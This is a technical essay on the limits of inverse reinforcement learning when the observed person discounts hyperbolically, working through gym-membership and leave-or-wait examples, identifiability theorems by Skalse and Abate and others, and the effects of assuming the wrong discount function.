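# Can inverse reinforcement learning identify the preferences of people who discount hyperbolically?

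## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and how time-inconsistent agents choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records the agent's choices, assumes a rule by which the agent's wants determine its choices, and works backwards from the choices to the wants. Machine-learning researchers use IRL when a system should serve human aims that nobody can write down as a formula. Economists study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, usually to predict how people would respond to a new tax or regulation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. In that application, researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360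 million parameters, to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Most of this work assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow. But people often resolve to save money or to exercise and then choose otherwise when the day comes, although nothing has changed except the date. Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known model of such reversals. It makes preferences harder to infer, because the agent's ranking of the options depends on how near they are.

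### A decision problem and its inverse

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person deciding whether to join a gym. The person first either buys a membership or goes home. After buying a membership, the person either exercises or goes home. Someone who exercises then enjoys the benefits. The episode ends when the person goes home or enjoys the benefits. The immediate rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home.

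In reinforcement learning, the situations (before buying, holding a membership, having exercised) are called *states* and the options in each are called *actions*. The *transitions* specify which state follows each action. Here they are certain, but in general they are probabilities. The numbers make up the *reward function*. The states, actions, transitions and reward function, together with a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones, form a Markov decision process. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

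A reinforcement-learning algorithm computes a policy from a reward function. IRL infers the reward function from the policy, which requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's policy follows from its rewards. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best available action. Under this assumption, zero reward is always a solution, because if every reward is zero, all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes this when tracing IRL back to papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise points out that no single experiment can establish that the agent's reward function is not constant.

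A more informative model allows for mistakes. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted rewards that the agent expects afterwards. The *softmax* or *Boltzmann* rule makes the probability of an action rise with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The parameter β sets the amount of noise. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative. With β = 1 the agent takes the better action about 73 percent of the time, with β = 5 more than 99 percent of the time, and with β close to zero it might as well toss a coin. (Economists use the same letter for present bias, a weight on everything that is not immediate. The two parameters have nothing to do with each other.)

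Under this rule, an agent that often picks the worse of two options must value them almost equally, and an agent that rarely does must value them very differently. Since log[P(a|s)/P(b|s)] = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)], an observer who knows β can calculate the differences in value from how often the agent chooses each action. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits all behavior, because it would make the agent choose every action equally often. Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always picks the best option, but part of each option's reward is a temporary shock that only the person can see. If the shocks follow a particular distribution, the choices look to an outsider exactly like softmax noise.

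### Discounting and preference reversal

The value Q depends on how much the agent now values later rewards. A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. *Exponential discounting* uses d(t) = γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, so each step of delay removes the same proportion of the value. *Hyperbolic discounting* uses d(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Its weight drops steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, an approximation that economists find easier to handle, gives weight 1 to the present and βδ^t to every later step. A β below 1 represents present bias, and δ is the long-run discount factor.

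In a standard example, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The calculation below uses one-day steps to show which discount functions produce this pattern.

| Discounting | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 |
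|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 100 against 104.5: waits | 21.5 against 22.4: waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: takes $100 | 3.23 against 3.44: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 87.1: takes $100 | 59.2 against 64.4: waits |

The value k = 1 is extreme, since it makes a dollar a month away worth about three cents today, but any k above 0.1 gives the same reversal. An exponential discounter never reverses, whatever the value of γ, because the extra thirty days of delay multiply the value of both options by the same factor, so the choice is between 100 and 110γ both times.

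*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan at any moment. Strotz showed that, even if all expectations about the future come true, the person will confirm the original plan every time only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate, which makes it exponential. In this "harmony case", as Strotz called it, a person who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives those two years the same relative importance on reaching 1957.

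His result assumes that the weight on a reward depends on its delay from the present, not on its calendar date. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this assumption and let the agent use different weights at every age. They proved that plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when the weights at each age are a rescaled copy of the weights at the start, so that the ratio between the weights on any two future dates never changes. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and not at all about anything later is therefore consistent, although its discounting is not exponential. If the weights depend on delay alone, consistency requires the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) to be the same for every t, which is true only of exponential discounting, γ^t. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting don't meet this requirement, so an agent that uses either can be *time-inconsistent*, meaning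 that it ranks the same future options differently as they come nearer, without having learned anything new.

### Three ways to plan

The gym example turns on exactly this failure. Skalse and Abate give the person hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, so that rewards zero, one and two steps away have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Seen from the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth

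−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

Going home at once is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it is worth −1, so the full plan is the best of the three. Once the person has the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0, so the ranking has reversed even though the rewards are the same.

An exponential discounter with these rewards who acts without error never buys the membership and then goes home without exercising, because that sequence costs 1 and gains nothing. If γ is above about 0.59, the full plan has positive value at the start and exercising still has positive value at the gym, so the person buys the membership and exercises. If γ is lower, the person does not buy it.

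A hyperbolic discounter's choices depend on how it deals with its own future changes of mind, and the discount function does not specify this. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent.

A *resolute* agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. In the example, it buys the membership and exercises, even though by then it would prefer to go home.

A *naive* agent recomputes the best plan in every state and takes that plan's first step, without foreseeing that it will abandon the rest. It buys the membership because the full plan is worth 1, but then goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes as judged from the start. A naive agent can do much worse than this. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards at the present step and the next one, and is offered a prize that grows a little each time the agent leaves it. The agent always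 plans to collect the prize at the next step, but when it gets there, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never receives anything.

A *sophisticated* agent foresees its later choices and plans around them. At the start, it knows that it would not exercise after buying, so it compares buying and then going home, worth −1, with going home straight away, worth 0. It therefore never buys.

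Much of this goes back to Strotz. His "spendthrift" keeps revising plans without recognising the inconsistency, and his "strategy of consistent planning" is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out. He also described how people who foresee the problem can get what they first wanted by ruling out or penalising the later choice. He did this himself by taking his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. In the gym example, a sophisticated agent at the start would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced it to exercise. A naive agent would see no use for the contract because it expects to exercise anyway.

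Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated planning all amount to ordinary optimal behaviour under exponential discounting. Under any other discount function, an observer has to choose among them, or find some way to tell them apart, before inferring the agent's preferences. The choice also affects what kind of data is suitable. A resolute agent's original plan may call for different actions in the same state at different times, so a record of how often it takes each action in each state may not describe its behaviour adequately. Naive and sophisticated agents don't need to keep track of time in this way.

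Skalse and Abate combine each type of planning with softmax noise. With β = 1, the naive agent buys the membership 73 percent of the time, and when it reaches the gym, it exercises 27 percent of the time. The sophisticated agent buys the membership only 27 percent of the time, but once it has one, it behaves the same way as the naive agent because there are no later choices to anticipate.

### What behaviour leaves open

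Even a correct behavioural model and unlimited data usually do not determine the rewards. Several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between them, a problem called *partial identifiability*. The gym problem, for example, has five rewards, one for each action in each state. But the person has a real choice in only two of the states, so the policy has only two free probabilities, three too few to determine the rewards.

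For an exponential discounter, researchers know what the missing numbers are. Pick any *potential function* Φ, which attaches a number to each state (zero where the episode ends), and change the reward for moving from state s to state s' by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The agent collects a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, whatever it does there. This operation is *potential shaping*. It lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and since choices depend only on differences in value, behaviour stays the same. Take γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 on holding a membership and 0 elsewhere:

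- Original rewards: buy −1, exercise −16, leave the gym 0, enjoy 30.
- Shaped rewards: buy 8, exercise −26, leave the gym −10, enjoy 30.

In both lines, the value of buying is 8.9 higher than that of going home, and the value of exercising is 11 higher than that of leaving, so a softmax agent chooses each action with the same probability under either set of rewards. But the original rewards describe someone who slightly dislikes buying a membership, while the shaped rewards describe someone who loves buying one and hates leaving the gym.

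Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that for softmax agents with exponential discounting there is only one other ambiguity: reward can be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes as long as its average stays the same. In the gym example outcomes are certain, so the free choice of Φ in each of the three states accounts exactly for the three missing numbers.

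Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues consider the data sufficient for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result for that purpose. An observer can use either line above to predict what the gym-goer will do next week in the same gym. They can also use it to compute the best policy for an exponential discounter in that setting, because shaping preserves the best actions as well.

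For other purposes, the difference between the original and shaped rewards matters. Suppose the gym goes bankrupt, so buying a membership no longer brings any benefit. Under the original rewards, the purchase has a reward of −1, so the person should stop buying. An observer who had settled on the shaped rewards and assigned them to actions regardless of outcome would give the purchase a reward of 8 and predict that the person keeps buying. Rawat and Rust state the general result that reward functions differing only by shaping imply the same behaviour under the transitions in the data but can imply different behaviour once the transitions change.

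The purpose of inferring a reward function matters most when the discount function changes. Skalse and Abate distinguish *imitation learning*, where a reward function only has to help a machine reproduce what a person does, from *preference elicitation*, where it has to represent what the person actually prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very accurately and still miss what the person values. To act on the smoker's behalf, a system might need to work out what the smoker would do without a bias toward immediate rewards. That means taking rewards inferred under hyperbolic discounting and computing the best policy under another discount function. Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour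 can leave the rewards too ambiguous for this.

In practice the observer does not know the discount function either. The naive gym-goer with β = 1 buys 73 percent of the time and exercises 27 percent of the time. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and the same level of noise produces identical frequencies if buying is worth 1, exercising −28, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The first person wants to exercise but keeps failing to follow through, while the second likes having a membership and has no wish to use it. A friend's offer to come along to the gym might help the first but would be unwelcome to the second. An observer could not tell the two apart from their choices in this setting, however long the observation lasted.

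To identify the preferences of people who discount hyperbolically, IRL therefore has to infer both their rewards and how they discount and plan, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Even if both inferences were correct, anyone who wanted to act on a person's behalf might still have to decide which of that person's preferences should count. The naive hyperbolic discounter in Skalse and Abate's gym example prefers exercising when looking ahead from the start, but prefers going home once in the gym.

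## Proofs when the discount function is known

In the easiest version of the problem, only the rewards are unknown. Suppose an observer knows a person's discount function, how the person plans, how noisy the choices are and what each action leads to, and has watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. Skalse and Abate showed that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent then determines the rewards up to one free number per state. The choice of these numbers can change which policy is best when the rewards are evaluated with a different discount function.

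### A value function for each kind of planner

An exponential discounter needs only one value for each state, because a three-step delay, for example, only multiplies that value by γ³. Q(s,a) is then the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This recursion fails for other discount functions, because the relative weights of the rewards after a state depend on how far away the state is. Skalse and Abate therefore define a different Q for each type of planner. V(s,n) is the highest expected total that any plan can achieve from state s if the first reward gets weight d(n), the next d(n+1), and so on.

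A naive agent values an action at

Q_N(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + V(s',1)],

where E averages over the states s' that may follow.

A resolute agent keeps the weights it had at the start, so its values depend on the time t as well as the state:

Q_R(s,t,a) = E[d(t)R(s,a,s') + V(s',t+1)].

(The preprint omits the factor d(t). Without it the resolute gym-goer would skip the exercise, because −16 + 30/3 is negative, although Skalse and Abate describe that agent as exercising.)

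The formula for a sophisticated agent is the same as the naive one, except that it values the next state by what the agent will actually do there instead of by the best plan. This makes the definition circular, and when options tie, the same action can have different values depending on how the agent breaks the tie. Suppose an agent with d(t) = 1/(1+t) can take 1/2 now or move on to a second choice, between 1 at once and 2 one step later. When it reaches the second choice, the agent values both options at 1, but from the start they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent would take the 1, moving on is worth 1/2, the same as the reward available now. If it would wait for the 2, moving on is worth 2/3, so it should move on. Both ways of behaving are sophisticated. This can't happen with exponential discounting, because options that tie tomorrow also tie today.

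Skalse and Abate adopt the convention that a sophisticated agent chooses among tied actions with equal probability, which makes moving on worth 7/12. They prove that exactly one sophisticated policy follows this convention whenever episodes are *bounded*, meaning that they end within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does.

Softmax noise then turns each Q into a policy. None of these agents accounts for its own noise when predicting what it will do later. The sophisticated gym-goer, for example, expects always to go home from the gym without exercising, although noise sometimes makes it exercise. Rawat and Rust draw the same distinction among models with exponential discounting, where some treat random choices as mistakes and others include the effect of later random shocks in the values.

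### What the behaviour determines

Since softmax choices depend only on differences in value, two reward functions lead a naive agent to behave identically exactly when

Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, with both Qs calculated by the naive formula. Skalse and Abate call this *naive potential shaping*, and define *sophisticated potential shaping* in the same way from the sophisticated values. Their Theorems 6 and 7 state that behaviour determines the rewards up to these transformations.

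Those two theorems follow almost directly from the definitions. Theorem 5 is more substantial because it establishes that a suitable reward function exists for every possible Φ, so the number in each state can be chosen freely. The proof builds the rewards backwards from the end of the episode. In states where every action ends the episode, the value of an action is just its reward, so subtracting Φ(s) from each reward is enough. One step earlier, the later rewards are already set, so the value of continuing is known, and the immediate reward can be chosen to make the total Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s). Repeating this step back to the start gives the remaining rewards.

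With exponential discounting, a single formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), does all of this in every environment. No such formula exists in general for naive and sophisticated agents, so the rewards have to be constructed separately for each environment.

If the observer already knew the reward of one action in every state, the backward construction would determine all the other rewards and remove the ambiguity. Economists often make this assumption for exponential discounters, but Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly yet mispredict what happens when circumstances change. The assumption is also demanding, because in a state with only one available action, the observer must know that action's reward from some other source.

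### Leaving now or waiting

To illustrate the remaining freedom, suppose a person with d(t) = 1/(1+t) can leave now for one payoff or wait three steps, with no reward in the meantime, for another. Since d(3) = 1/4, the person values the later payoff at a quarter of its size.

| | Leaving pays 10, waiting pays 8 | Leaving pays 20, waiting pays 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own values | 10 against 2: gap of 8 | 20 against 12: gap of 8 |
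| Values with γ = 0.9 | 10 against 5.8: leave | 20 against 35: wait |
| Person's own values if the wait is one step | 10 against 4: gap of 6 | 20 against 24: gap of −4 |

Because the gap is 8 in both columns, a softmax chooser leaves equally often with either pair of payoffs, so observing this choice can't distinguish the pairs, however often it is repeated. But someone who evaluated the payoffs with γ = 0.9 would want the person to leave with one pair and wait with the other. Shortening the wait to one step distinguishes the pairs, because a person with payoffs of 20 and 48 would then usually wait.

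The agent makes only one decision, so it never abandons an earlier plan, and naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave alike. The ambiguity comes from seeing one weighted comparison of two payoffs, 10 − 8/4 or 20 − 48/4, when the evaluator needs a comparison with different weights.

In general, adding any amount x to the payoff for leaving and x/d(t) to the payoff that arrives after t steps raises the person's own value for both options by x. In the example x is 10, so the later payoff rises by 40. An evaluator with γ = 0.9 values that rise at 29.2, which is more than enough to reverse the evaluator's ranking. Any x above about 2.2 would reverse it, since waiting already has the higher value to the evaluator when the payoffs are 12.2 and 16.8.

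Theorem 8 generalises this. If two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to fit within the environment's number of states, there is an environment in which every reward function can be paired with another that produces the same behaviour as the first under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. If the person discounts non-exponentially, the second reward function can also be chosen to have a different best policy under exponential discounting. The result holds for any levels of noise.

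That proof uses a chain of waiting states built for the purpose, so its result might not hold in ordinary environments. Theorem 9 applies whenever the agent's choice of action can affect the probability of entering some state other than the end of the episode, which is true of nearly every decision problem. But it adds the requirement that the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step.

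The proof picks such a state, chosen so that earlier decisions cannot affect whether the agent reaches it. It adds x to the reward for entering the state and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for every way of leaving it. The bonus and the later loss cancel for an agent deciding whether to enter, but not for an evaluator who gives the next step a different weight, so a large enough x changes that evaluator's best action. For a person with d(t) = 1/(1+t), Theorem 9 applies to every exponential evaluator except the one with γ = 1/2. Theorem 8 still applies to that evaluator because the two discount functions differ at the second step, where the weights are 1/3 and 1/4.

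Skalse and Abate state Theorem 9 for resolute agents too, but the proof fails for them. A resolute agent deciding at time t gives the bonus weight d(t) and the loss weight d(t+1), and under hyperbolic discounting these cancel only at t = 0. Suppose a resolute agent may have to choose between leaving and waiting one step, either at time 0 or at time 1. Payoffs of 10 and 8 give a gap of 6 at time 0, and so do payoffs of 20 and 28. At time 1 the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, and the gaps become 2.3 and 0.7. An observer who sees both occasions can work out both payoffs, so no twin exists. The theorem's claim about resolute agents should therefore count as unproven, and this environment is an exception to it.

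### Does it follow that IRL is insufficient?

From these theorems, Skalse and Abate conclude that "IRL alone can be insufficient to adequately characterise the preferences of such agents". The theorems alone do not establish this, because they leave no doubt about the agent's policy in the observed environment. An observer who inferred payoffs of 20 and 48 when the true payoffs were 10 and 8 would still correctly predict that the person nearly always leaves, so the error would not affect a system that only had to imitate the person.

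Some predictions about changed circumstances are also the same under either pair of payoffs. Suppose the person has to pay a fee of 9 to leave. The gap falls from 8 to −1 under both pairs, so the observer can predict that the person will now tend to wait. If the delay changes instead, the prediction depends on which pair is correct. Rawat and Rust similarly report that, for exponential discounters, some predictions about new policies hold for every reward function that fits the data.

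The same problem arises with exponential discounting. An exponential discounter with γ of about 0.63 also gives a weight of 1/4 to a payoff three steps away. That person would behave identically under the two pairs of payoffs, and an evaluator with γ = 0.9 would again recommend leaving in one case and waiting in the other. The theorems apply to any two discount functions that differ in the required way, including two exponential ones. The problem comes from choosing to evaluate the rewards with weights other than the agent's, and that choice needs a reason.

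For an exponential discounter, the reason has to come from outside, for instance from a view that people should be more patient. A hyperbolic discounter may supply one personally. Consider the same person two steps before the choice, when the payoff for leaving is two steps away and the payoff for waiting is five:

- With payoffs of 10 and 8, the person values leaving at 3.3 and waiting at 1.3, and so already prefers to leave.
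- With payoffs of 20 and 48, the person values leaving at 6.7 and waiting at 8, and so prefers to wait, but will change their mind when the time comes.

One of these people is content to leave and the other gives in to temptation, but both behave the same way at the moment of choice. An observer who knows the discount function exactly therefore still cannot tell whether the person has conflicting preferences. This problem does not arise for exponential discounters, because their rankings never reverse. This is the strongest reason to think the result matters more for hyperbolic discounters, but it does not show that someone acting on the person's behalf should follow the earlier preference.

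Skalse and Abate's appendix also shows that a hyperbolic discounter who compares two policies far enough before the episode prefers the one with the higher undiscounted total reward. So does an exponential discounter with γ close enough to 1. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences far in advance therefore give a definite ranking, at least between policies whose totals differ, but choices made close to the rewards may not reveal it.

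The same difficulty can arise when the agent's way of planning changes but the discount function does not, a case that Theorems 8 and 9 do not cover. In the gym problem, a naive person with rewards of 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else behaves exactly like a naive person with the original rewards. A sophisticated agent would usually buy a membership with the new rewards but usually not with the original ones. An observer therefore cannot tell from the naive behaviour what this person would do after learning to foresee changes of mind.

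### How far the theorems reach

All the identification theorems assume finitely many states and bounded episodes. Some such restriction is hard to avoid under hyperbolic discounting because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum. A person would therefore assign infinite value to receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever.

No state can occur twice in a bounded episode, because an agent that could return to a state might keep looping past the deadline. A smoker who decides every morning whether to smoke is therefore in a new state each day, and the theorems allow the reward for smoking to differ from day to day. An observer could assume that the reward for smoking stays the same, but the theorems do not use that information.

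Longer problems also raise a difficulty for the model of the agent. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can either take a reward of 1, after which it will almost certainly face the same choice again, or start on a path that leads to a reward of 100 after 29 steps. Starting now is worth 3.3 after discounting. If the agent expects to start next time, taking the small reward first is worth about 4.1, so it should put off starting. If it expects to put off starting every time, the small rewards are worth only 3.0, so it should start now. No fixed choice is consistent with the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, so every sophisticated policy has to randomise. The exact identification results do not cover this kind of repeated temptation, which hyperbolic discounting is supposed to describe.

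Skalse and Abate give no exact result for resolute agents, even in bounded episodes. A resolute agent's values depend on time, so the shift that leaves its behaviour unchanged may need to vary over time, but the reward function cannot. The backward construction can then require two different rewards for the same action at different times.

One approach may be to treat a resolute agent as an agent with no discounting whose rewards shrink over time, from R to d(1)R to d(2)R, since the two behave the same way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary over time and narrows the ambiguity by assuming, for example, that they switch only a few times or depend on a shared set of features. A known discount function would constrain how the rewards change much more tightly. This approach does not work for naive or sophisticated agents, because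 they restart discounting at every step.

Theorems 8 and 9 guarantee that every reward function has a misleading twin, but they do not establish how far the twin is from the original or how likely an algorithm is to choose it. In the leaving example, the advice changes only if the twin raises the payoff for leaving from 10 to more than 12.2, so an observer who knew on other grounds that leaving could not be worth more than 12 could rule the twin out. Because the theorems allow rewards of any size, they show only what an observer can infer from behaviour alone, and modest background knowledge might let the observer infer much more.

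### Evidence from several environments or agents

A second comparison of the two payoffs may identify them when one comparison does not. If L is the payoff for leaving and W is the payoff for waiting, a three-step wait reveals L − W/4 and a one-step wait reveals L − W/2. If these differences are 8 and 6, L must be 10 and W must be 8. Comparing two people with the same payoffs but different known discount functions would also work, since each function would give W a different weight.

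Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for exponential discounters. Their agents choose by a softmax rule and allow for their own future noise. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, they show that exactly one reward function produces the policy and has v as its values:

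r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets the amount of noise. The behaviour supplies the first term but gives no information about v. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the way an action's value combines its immediate reward with the agent's preferences over future states. Changing the discount factor or the transitions changes how the two are combined.

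Their theorem concerns two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors or transitions. Each agent has its own unknown v, and the two formulas must give the same reward for every action in every state. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the rewards, each up to a constant. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect such an agent's choices.

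Cao and colleagues' condition for this is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A matrix built from the transitions and discount factors must have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains 2|S| − 1 independent equations.

When two agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. In each state, the next-state probabilities under every other action are subtracted from those under one chosen action, and |S| − 1 of the resulting rows must be linearly independent. The leaving example has five states, counting the end, but a real choice in only one of them, so the rank is 1 when it should be 4. The two gaps above were enough only because the observer already knew that waiting gives no reward. If each step might be pleasant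 or unpleasant, several rewards would remain possible even with two discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show how such prior knowledge can help in general by working out the rank required when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some ambiguity can remain no matter how many agents are observed. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does, the rewards are never fully identifiable. For example, a person may enjoy sunny days, but since no action brings them about, no choice reveals the enjoyment. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because a reward that no action can affect does not change which action is best. They also give conditions under which rewards inferred from several agents lead to the best policy in a new environment, even if those rewards are not fully identified.

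An observer can learn more about an agent's reward by designing the environments it acts in. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm for an observer who can place the agent in any environment, which an observer of ordinary life cannot do. The algorithm identifies a reward on d states to within ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments.

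Cao and colleagues prove that observing a single exponential discounter can be enough to identify the rewards if the problem ends at a known time, the rewards stay the same throughout and the reward at the end is known. The agent must also be able to reach every state by paths of a common length, and its actions must sufficiently vary how much time it spends in each state. The agent has less future to weigh as the deadline approaches, so observing the same choice at different times provides the variation that would otherwise have to come from different environments.

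None of these theorems covers hyperbolic discounters. The proofs rely on the exponential recursion, in which one number per state summarises the future. The hyperbolic case is just as easy when there is only one decision, as the leaving example shows. But a naive agent with later decisions bases its values on the best plan from each state, and that plan depends on the rewards the observer is trying to infer. For a sophisticated agent, small changes in the rewards can change a later choice and so abruptly change the value of an earlier action. Observing such agents in several environments would surely help too, but no one has proved how many environments are needed or how different they must be.

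More recent work has mostly extended the theory in other directions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that, when the transitions and the discount factor are fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this result to very general spaces of states and actions, with rewards that may change at each step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) covers general discount functions, but it trains agents on known rewards instead of inferring rewards from behaviour. Its method lets the policy depend on time, as a resolute agent's policy must, and outperforms an earlier method that did not allow this.

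Even when the equations have a single solution, real data may not be enough to estimate it accurately. Cao and colleagues point out that when the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the rewards. With waits of one and three steps, the payoff for waiting is 4 times the difference between the two gaps, so an error in that difference produces an error 4 times as large in the payoff. With waits of ten and eleven steps, the factor is 132, because the hyperbolic weights 1/11 and 1/12 are nearly equal. The gaps may also be hard to measure. At β = 1, a gap of 8 means that the person waits about once in 3,000 choices, so an observer would need many thousands of choices to estimate it well.

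### Assuming the wrong discount rate

These results all assume that the observer has the right discount function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also by Skalse and Abate, examines the case where the observer assumes the wrong discount factor for an exponential discounter. It uses a strict standard, under which the inferred rewards must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true ones. If potential shaping leaves a behavioural model unchanged, as it does the usual softmax model, then the model fails this standard for any error in the discount factor, however small, in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

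In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that bringing the assumed discount factor closer to the true one does not guarantee that the inferred reward gets close to the true reward. The proof measures error with STARC metrics, which compare two reward functions by how they rank policies and ignore their overall scale.

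In the leaving example, this can happen if the observer knows neither payoff. Suppose the person discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, and leaving pays 10 while waiting three steps pays 8. The gap in value between leaving and waiting is then 4.17. Suppose also that the observer assumes γ = 0.89. An observer who knows that leaving pays 10 infers a payoff of 8.3 for waiting, which is close to the true 8. But if neither payoff is known, payoffs of 130 for leaving and 178.5 for waiting fit the behaviour just as well. Under the true γ, those payoffs slightly favour waiting, although the person is better off leaving.

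Such a pair exists for any error in γ, but it requires larger payoffs as the error shrinks. The theorem therefore describes the worst case over all reward functions that fit the behaviour. An algorithm biased toward small rewards, or an observer who knows one of the payoffs, may do much better.

For hyperbolic discounting, the more relevant mistake is to assume that discounting is exponential. Skalse and Abate name errors in the form of the discount function as a subject for further work. In a simple case, assuming exponential discounting makes an observer underestimate the later payoff. Suppose the hyperbolic person can get 20 by leaving or 48 by waiting, and the observer knows that leaving pays 20 but assumes γ = 0.9. The person values waiting at 12, so the observer infers a later payoff of 12/0.729, or about 16.5. The observer mistakes the person's impatience for a lack of interest in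 the later payoff, and would advise leaving. With the true payoffs and the same γ, the observer would advise waiting.

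## Proofs when discounting or planning is unknown

An observer who does not know how a person discounts might hope to learn it from the same choices that reveal the rewards. Econometricians have studied this problem for decades in work on dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust explain that many machine-learning models give the agent a bonus for behaving unpredictably, which leads to the same softmax formula as the private shocks in economists' models. Most proofs about one kind of model therefore carry over to the other. In the economists' notation, β denotes present bias and rewards are measured in units of the noise, so the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the gap in value between them.

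### Any discount factors fit

Rust (1994) and, in more detail, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone cannot determine both the rewards and the discount factor of an exponential discounter. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) proved a version of this result for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They set the reward of one reference option to zero in every state and showed that, for any assumed β and δ, exactly one set of rewards for the other options reproduces the observed choices.

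The proof works backwards from the last period, as Skalse and Abate's does. Suppose a person decides in period 1 whether to buy a gym day pass and in period 2 whether to use it. Nothing happens after period 2, and staying at home always has a reward of 0. The person buys the pass 73 percent of the time and, having bought it, uses it 27 percent of the time.

- In period 2 there is no future to discount. Odds of 27 to 73 have a log of −1, so using the pass has an average reward of −1.
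- Having the pass is still worth log(1 + e^−1), or 0.31, because on some days a private shock makes exercise attractive. (Unlike Skalse and Abate's agents, this person takes later shocks into account.)
- In period 1 the log of the odds is 1, which must equal the reward for buying plus 0.31βδ. If βδ is 0.6, buying has a reward of 0.81. If βδ is 0.95, it has a reward of 0.70.

In a longer problem, the observer repeats the last step, moving back one period at a time. For any assumed β and δ, the observer can choose current rewards that account for whatever behavior future rewards don't explain. The same construction works for a naive agent or for hyperbolic discounting.

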